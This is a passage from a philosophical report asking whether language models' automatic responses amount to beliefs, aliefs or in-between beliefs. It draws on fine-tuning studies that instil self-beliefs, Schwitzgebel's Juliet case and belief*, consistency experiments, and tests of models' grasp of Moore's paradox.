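The argument from inference depends on whether an automatic response leads to further conclusions. The most relevant evidence is in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026). The study tests an idea from Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist whose work underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that one core belief, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate reactions, what she notices, how she copes and how she explains events.

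The researchers used six core beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They combined everyday events, such as a late bus, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" For each of the 343 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a short reaction from the perspective of each belief. The reactions almost never named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions from one belief at a time.

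To test the results, clinicians wrote 96 new situations with six possible replies each, one for every belief. A model's choice was the reply with the highest average log probability per token:

score = (1 ÷ number of tokens in the reply) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

Wu and colleagues looked mainly at kinds of questions the training had not covered, such as general statements about oneself, ways of coping and explanations of events. They compared three accounts of what the training might have done.

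| Account | What it predicts for the new questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model linked the wording of the reactions | Choices change in no particular direction | Choices moved towards the trained belief in all ten models, by 14 to 24 percentage points from a baseline of 17 per cent |
| The model picked up a gloomy or cheerful tone | All three negative or all three positive beliefs rise together | Tone had an effect, but the trained belief made up 46 to 52 per cent of the choices with the right tone, where 33 per cent would be even |
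| The model acquired the belief | The trained belief rises in particular | True for five beliefs; training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" more |

Fine-tuning on neutral reactions did not produce the shift. Copying did not explain it either, since none of the 576 test replies appeared in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B still shifted by 15 points on the one-third of test questions where similar wording helped least.

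The training also changed what the models did on unrelated tasks. On multiple-choice questions about facts, models trained as "incapable" and "capable" got about the same number right. But when the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, the "incapable" models chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both could answer. The phrase had appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions. It had appeared in 5 of the "worthless" reactions, but training on those had a smaller effect on this task.

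### What an associationist could answer

The result for "I don't know" looks like an inference. Someone who believes she is incapable will tend to conclude that her answer is probably wrong, and these models behaved as if they had drawn that conclusion about subjects their training never mentioned. This supports the propositional reading more than anything in the word association tests, where each response only paired a name with a word.

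An associationist could object that Wu and colleagues tested only a weak version of association, in which a model links the wording of its training examples. Pretraining teaches a model much richer connections. In ordinary text, people who belittle their abilities also hesitate, expect to fail and admit that they don't know things. Training on one part of this pattern could strengthen the rest without any inference, and Gendler describes aliefs as clusters that work in this way. Wu and colleagues found that the effect remained in nine of ten models after they controlled for each reply's similarity in meaning to the training text, but associations often connect dissimilar things, such as salt and pepper.

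The binding argument gives the associationist a stronger reply. The belief "I am incapable" is about one individual, so it should not change what the model thinks of anybody else. Wu and colleagues rewrote the test to ask about Sam, who appeared in some of the training data, and Jordan, who appeared in none of it. Within each way of presenting the training data, the shifts in judgements about the model, Sam and Jordan differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. There was some binding, because models trained on Sam's thoughts changed more in their judgements of Sam, and those trained on their own reactions changed more in their judgements of themselves. But most of the effect spread to everyone, which makes it more like a mood than a fear of one particular object. The propositional reading remains tenable only if the models learned something more general, such as "people are incapable".

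The effect also depended surprisingly little on the situation. A belief about competence should matter more in an exam than in a quarrel with a friend, but the researchers didn't find this. When they subtracted the score each reply received after the prompt "Say something", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. This is equally awkward for the belief and alief accounts, because a belief is supposed to combine with the facts of a case, and a feature of the situation is supposed to set off an alief.

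The models may have learned to write as a certain kind of character. A prompt describing such a character, without fine-tuning, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Playing a character consistently takes a lot of inference, but the inferences are about what the character would say, and the model doesn't have to treat the character's view of itself as true. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses that works as Beck's theory predicts.

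The training did not instill a belief-discordant alief. A person with such an alief would say that she is capable and hesitate anyway. The models' choices among general statements about themselves instead shifted along with their reactions, by 19 to 32 points.

A follow-up experiment could create that conflict. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, and Mandelbaum's rescue of alief depends on that response. An experimenter could show an "incapable" model that it had answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, ask it to rate its own ability, and then give it new questions with "I don't know" as an option. If the model rated itself as capable and went back to answering, the training had probably produced an ordinary quasi-belief. If it rated itself as capable but kept choosing "I don't know" until it had practised answering, it might have the kind of state that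 Mandelbaum challenged defenders of alief to find. The experimenter would also have to show that the state represents something about the model and does not just make a phrase more likely.

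## Does in-between belief describe the cases better?

Suppose the "incapable" model rates itself as capable after seeing its test score, but keeps answering "I don't know". Gendler could say it has a belief and a conflicting alief, while Mandelbaum could say it has two conflicting beliefs. Both descriptions assume the model either has a particular belief or lacks it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects that assumption in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, where he argues that people who sincerely say one thing and regularly act otherwise are in between believing it and not believing it.

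### Juliet

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a fictional white philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence convincing, and often defends it in arguments. But on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. Insightful comments surprise her more when they come from black students, although black students make them as often as the others do. This bias affects her grading. When she is hiring, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent. She may know this and try to correct it, but she cannot always be on guard, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

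On Schwitzgebel's theory, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to say, do, feel and conclude certain things in various situations. In an example he borrows from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is thin will tend to say so, skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. Some exceptions have an excuse, since a person who doesn't see the other skaters can't warn them. But if every exception had an excuse, nobody's behaviour could ever count against their having a belief. So some people must have only part of the cluster, and Juliet is one of them.

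He compares Juliet to a computer that usually runs well but often crashes after printing. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, "Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent" is a good answer for someone predicting which side she will take in a debate, but a bad one for a black student deciding whether to take her class. The most accurate description lists how she reacts in different circumstances, without adding a "yes" or "no" on whether she believes it.

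### Reasoning and habit

Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler exaggerates the difference between beliefs that respond to evidence and aliefs that respond to habit. When he starts parking in a new place, the direction he walks out of his office changes, sometimes at once. When somebody tells him that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his spontaneous reactions to it change. He also cites Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported that bias against black people on the Implicit Association Test fell dramatically as people saw a great deal of Barack Obama's presidential campaign.

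The Obama example is weaker than the other two because Gendler would expect months of exposure to change an alief. The "LOL" example is harder for her to explain, since one correction can be enough to change the response.

Considered judgements may resist evidence. Juliet's belief in equality is part of her liberal politics, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give it up against good evidence. Reasoning also relies on habit. A logic teacher spots a fallacy in a student's homework immediately, probably by recognising a pattern. And Juliet's bias includes explicit judgements, such as how good a particular person's essay is, as well as feelings and gestures. Schwitzgebel concludes that the mind has no basic division between rational processes and others, so belief should not be assigned to only one side.

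These examples show that the boundary is blurred, but a blurred boundary can still be useful. The studies that Nagel cites found that automatic and stated attitudes can each change while the other stays the same, which would be surprising if they were one inseparable mixture. Schwitzgebel's objection is stronger against Gendler's definition of alief as arational. If some automatic reactions respond well to evidence, an automatic reaction is not necessarily an alief.

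Schwitzgebel also defends his view on practical grounds. If sincere judgement is enough for belief, people who disavow racism can easily assume that their conduct matches. In a 2008 draft of *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he called this a "noxiously comfortable view of ourselves". A developer who checks a model for bias only by asking for its opinions would make a similar mistake. But this is an argument about how to use the word "belief", and Gendler could avoid the danger by insisting that aliefs matter just as much.

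### What does Juliet believe?

Other philosophers say Juliet has a definite belief, or more than one. Most of them were writing about other examples, so *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* extends their views to her case.

Aaron Zimmerman's view implies that Juliet simply believes the races are equally intelligent. One of his reasons is that it would be odd to call such a person ignorant or to try to persuade her with arguments she already accepts. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be odd, but points out that it would be just as odd to praise her for her deep egalitarian convictions.

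David Hunter's view implies the opposite, that Juliet believes black people are less intelligent. She rejects this belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Schwitzgebel finds this answer attractive because Juliet's students have to live with her reactions, not her arguments. But it leaves out her considered judgement. It also implies that she could truthfully say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false." This sounds almost as strange as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody could sensibly assert. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.

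According to Darrell Rowbottom, some people like Juliet change their minds with the context. On this view, she believes in equality during a debate and loses confidence in it in front of a class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also have both reactions at once, as when she agrees with a black student's essay on equality but gives it too low a mark.

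Brie Gertler seems to think that Juliet has both beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks that saying so adds only confusion once we know how Juliet reacts in each situation. Schwitzgebel dismisses this view too quickly, because a second belief would do more than label her reactions. It should combine with her other beliefs and lead to new conclusions, which is the kind of evidence Mandelbaum looks for.

Gendler denies that her own subjects are in between, because she thinks a person with a belief-discordant alief fully believes what she sincerely endorses. Schwitzgebel agrees with her about the glass floor. In a note to the 2008 draft, he accepts that a man who stands trembling on it believes that it will hold him. Only a few of the man's dispositions are out of line with this belief, and he doesn't draw conclusions as if the floor were weak. Juliet's bias, by contrast, affects her judgements about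 many people. Schwitzgebel adds in another note that a biased score on an association test alone may not be enough to put someone in Juliet's position.

The disagreement is partly about how widely a reaction affects what a person does and feels. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, tests this by asking how a person would act and feel if she really believed the opposite of what she says. Someone who believed the Skywalk was dangerous would be terrified and try to get off, so a visitor who only hesitates has an alief. A person with a phobia who refuses to step onto it behaves like someone who believes it is dangerous, so she has contradictory beliefs. Albahari says the same of Juliet, who acts just like a person who believes that the races are unequal. But if someone's bias shows up only in psychological tests, Albahari calls it an alief.

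Albahari also discusses a man who flips a light switch although he knows that the bulb is broken. He completes the action, which is more than a readiness to act, but he would stop as soon as he noticed his mistake. Albahari therefore attributes to him an in-between belief that the light works, alongside his full belief that it doesn't. This may be the closest of her cases to the model that writes "dog" although it knows the fox jumped over a cat.

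Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, question whether belief is involved in such cases. A person may favour white students because she feels more comfortable with them, while fully believing that everybody is equally intelligent. This explanation fits the chatbots that matched their own names with good words, since favouring a product does not require a false belief about it. It fits Juliet less well, because her surprise at a good essay shows that she expected a worse one, which a preference for certain company would not explain.

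### Is there a typical profile for each belief?

Schwitzgebel claims that his account has an advantage over theories that identify a belief with a stored representation, because those theories seem to imply that the representation is either present or absent. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that a representation can be present without affecting what a person does at a given moment. They think "in-between" lumps together several different conditions.

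One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a person who can no longer recall an old friend's name, Konstantin, but could pick it from a list. Moore and Botterill say that the memory is still stored but has become hard to retrieve. Another example is Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates. Moore and Botterill think he has conflicting beliefs. A third is Ben, who reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed but drives towards it the next morning. He may have the new belief but be too tired to use it, and so drive his usual route out of habit.

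Moore and Botterill change the Juliet case from a judgement about intelligence to one about beauty. Their Juliet judges the races equally beautiful but responds more favourably to pictures of conventional white beauty. They attribute this to a conscious belief and a separate unconscious state that carries information. That state seems a good deal like alief, though they don't call it that.

Moore and Botterill also object that beliefs have no typical pattern of behaviour to match. What a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else in her mind. Socrates believed his cup contained hemlock, and he still drank it. If two people believe it is 6.30 a.m., one may jump out of bed and the other go back to sleep. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do almost nothing. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs store information, and that the rest of the mind determines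 how a person uses it.

Schwitzgebel can answer that the relevant dispositions include unusual ones. His example is someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous and might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor. Wearing them fits her belief that they are hideous, given what she wants. But we can recognise that it fits only because we already know what the belief is about. A list of dispositions may therefore be good evidence of a belief without explaining what the belief is.

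Moore and Botterill's distinction between storing and using information is especially useful for language models, because a probe can help show whether a model that writes "dog" has lost the fact about the cat or only failed to use it. These two failures might need different repairs, but a description based only on behaviour would not distinguish them.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel applies his approach to machines in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Superficialism about belief holds that whether something believes a claim depends on fairly observable facts about it, not on its inner machinery. He imagines an alien with insides completely unlike ours that recoils from plaid dungarees, refuses to buy them, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He argues that this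 is sensible because we care about beliefs mainly to know what others will do, feel and infer.

His list of relevant facts includes conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. A system with no experiences could therefore be an in-between believer at most. To avoid having to settle whether machines are conscious, he introduces belief*, with an asterisk, which requires the behaviour and the inferences but no experience. A language model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets these conditions well enough:

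- It consistently says so when someone asks directly.
- It often writes text that fits the claim when the claim matters to some other task.
- It rarely denies the claim, says it doesn't know, or denies something that obviously follows.
- It draws obvious conclusions from the claim when they matter to what it is writing.
- It keeps doing all this unless it gets new evidence against the claim.

This is more demanding than Chalmers's quasi-belief seems to be, because it explicitly requires stability and inference. Schwitzgebel thought models generally failed it. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted through the atomic numbers and correctly ended with cobalt. He didn't think the model had a belief* either way. But he allowed that models probably did have a belief* about Paris, and he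 expected them to improve. Today's best models are much steadier, so his examples illustrate the standard better than they provide evidence about current systems.

The conditions help sort the automatic responses in earlier sections. In the fox story, writing "dog" in the retelling goes against the second condition. If that is the only slip, the model resembles the man on the glass floor, and it seems fair to say the model believes* the animal was a cat. The dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found is much more like Juliet's. It affected the models' verdicts and criminal sentences as well as their choice of adjectives, so it is a better candidate for in-between belief*.

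### One believer or many?

Before we can call someone an in-between believer, we have to know that the conflicting dispositions belong to one believer. Juliet has one body and one memory, but a model's weights can run thousands of conversations at once, each with different instructions. In Banaji's experiments, a single line telling a model that it was ChatGPT was enough to bring out its bias. If each conversation contains a separate believer, fair answers in one and biased answers in another may come from two believers who disagree rather than from one in-between believer.

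Schwitzgebel faces a similar problem with beliefs that last only a moment. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he imagines meeting a man called Jerry at a party and forgetting the name within a minute. As he says "Nice to meet you, Jerry!", we can ask whether he would give the right name if someone asked him in the lobby. He would if we imagine his mind staying as it is during the greeting, but not if we imagine it has moved on to other things. Schwitzgebel thinks either reading can be reasonable, depending on why we want to know.

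The same choice exists for a model. Keeping the prompt fixed tells an experimenter about the model's dispositions in one conversation, while varying the instructions and persona tells her about the dispositions of the weights across many conversations. Rowbottom's idea of shifting belief may describe the weights well even when the model is consistent within each conversation. But to find a conflict like Juliet's, the experimenter should get the stated position and the contrary reaction in the same conversation, with the same persona.

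*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026) measured how consistent models are across tasks. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked for some form of probability judgement, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

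The researchers assumed that a model has one hidden degree of belief about each case, z, which lies between 0 and 1. For a decision between two actions, their formula was:

logit p(action | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, log[x ÷ (1 − x)]. The researchers estimated α and β separately for each prompt and kept β above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. For example, if α is 0 and β is 2, a belief of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) gives the action odds of 16 to 1, so the model takes it about 94 per cent of the time.

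They then estimated z from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the model's decisions on new cases, and did the same in reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Predictions for weaker models were much worse.

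Some prompts described the same choice in different ways. For example, an instruction to act if the probability is above one third should lead to the same decisions as a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act on the bet, but the strongest model hardly showed this effect. The weaker models are therefore better examples of a partly matching profile, although their decisions still followed the hidden belief to some extent.

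The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but the predictions did not detectably improve. A second number should have helped if one state controlled the models' probability judgements and another controlled their decisions. This counts against explaining the responses by a separate alief, at least in these tasks. But all 16 prompts asked about the matter directly, and Juliet might be just as consistent if someone asked her 16 direct questions about racial equality. We would learn more about alief if some of the prompts contained a familiar phrase or invited a stereotype.

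To compare a model with its individual conversations, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case. After each piece, they asked for a probability several times. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed one piece usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but less well than they predicted others that followed the same piece. So different conversations seem to start from similar beliefs and then diverge. The study didn't give the models different personas, which might separate the conversations further.

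### Moore's paradox

People whose reactions conflict with their judgement sometimes say so. In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues asked whether models understand why sentences like "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is" usually sound absurd. A visitor who has read the inspection results but still expects the glass to give way might say this and be right about both the skywalk and their own belief.

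Zheng and colleagues tested 11 open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed." A speaker makes the claim and then adds "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether this made sense. They generally accepted "but that's okay" most often, "but it isn't" least often, and Moore's "but I don't believe that" somewhere in between, as people do. Haiku was an exception when it used reasoning.

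In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Reading a sentence aloud does not commit her to it, so the absurdity should disappear. The models accepted Moore's version more often in this setting, by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the models had not merely become more willing to accept anything Robin said.

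The researchers then checked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each one. Separately, they asked which situations she was likely to be in when she said them. The two sets of answers should fit together:

p(situation | sentence) ∝ p(situation) × p(Robin says the sentence | situation)

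If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out. The models often broke this rule. For example, in one situation Robin has good evidence that a claim is true but believes it is false. Most models answered that she would deny the claim there and would not use Moore's sentence. Yet when given Moore's sentence, many of them answered that she might be in that situation. The four model families accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out when they answered without reasoning, and between 27 and 58 per cent with reasoning.

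Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning on some of the tests. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and apply a rule to it.

These were judgements about Robin, so they don't show whether any model is in between. They do make a model's own reports less convincing, because a model that wrote that it knew two groups were equal but didn't quite believe it might only be repeating what it had learned about how conflicted people talk. The results also look like a different kind of in-between case. The models can tell which sentences sound absurd, but they don't reliably use the connection between asserting and believing, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether they understand that connection.

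### One test result, described three ways

The three accounts are easiest to compare on a single result. In a word association task, GPT-4 assigned mostly sciences to "boy" and mostly arts and humanities to "girl", with a bias score of 0.43. Suppose a model gives this answer just after saying that girls are as good at science as boys. Suppose also that it could have answered "either" for any subject, since a forced choice might produce the stereotype without any real conflict.

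If the model has an alief, it believes that girls and boys are equally good at science, but the word "girl" also activates a cluster of arts subjects, and the belief doesn't control that activation. If it has contradictory beliefs, it believes both that girls and boys are equally good at science and that girls are worse, and the word test draws on the second belief. If it is in between, it has some of the dispositions of someone who believes in equality but lacks others, and there may be no further fact about what it believes.

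An experimenter could then tell the model that girls and boys at a certain school choose every subject equally often and get equal marks, and check that it accepts this. She could also ask it to reason before it answers, or fine-tune it on stories in which girls study physics and boys study poetry.

| Change | Alief | Contradictory beliefs | In-between belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model the facts | The score stays near 0.43 | The score falls, if the facts reach the second belief | No prediction |
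| Ask it to reason | The final score may fall, but the model starts out leaning towards the stereotype | The model may notice the contradiction and give up one belief, but the account doesn't specify which | No prediction |
| Retrain it on counterexamples | The score falls gradually, mostly for subjects like those in the stories | The score falls, and so does bias in related judgements, such as who will pass a physics exam | No prediction about the score, but the more reactions change, the closer the model comes to full belief |

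These predictions are this report's own, since none of the philosophers applies the accounts to such a test. The contradictory-belief account predicts how the score will change only if its defender can specify in advance which stored copies of the belief the facts will reach. Otherwise, if the score doesn't fall after the model learns the facts, the defender can say that the facts reached only one of several copies, as Mandelbaum said about the invented tribes.

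In-between belief makes no prediction in most of the table because it describes a pattern of dispositions without explaining what produces it. Schwitzgebel thinks habits sometimes respond to evidence at once and sometimes slowly, a view that fits any result. His account could still prove less useful than Gendler's. If the model's deliberate answers all went one way and its automatic ones all went the other, and each kind changed only by its own method, a developer would learn more from Gendler's division than from a list of reactions.

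Alief and contradictory belief can both explain why reasoning reduced the bias in Claude but not in Llama, so the existing results on reasoning do not show which account is right. Telling the model the facts would be a more informative test, especially if the experimenter then asked which of two students, a girl or a boy, was more likely to pass physics.

An alief limited to word associations would bias the word score but not the prediction about the exam. A second belief should affect both, because someone who thinks that girls are worse at science has a reason to predict that the boy will do better. If only the word score stayed biased, Schwitzgebel might not even call the model in between. It would simply believe that girls and boys are equally good at science, by the standard he applied to the man on the glass floor, because so little of its profile wouldn't fit that belief.
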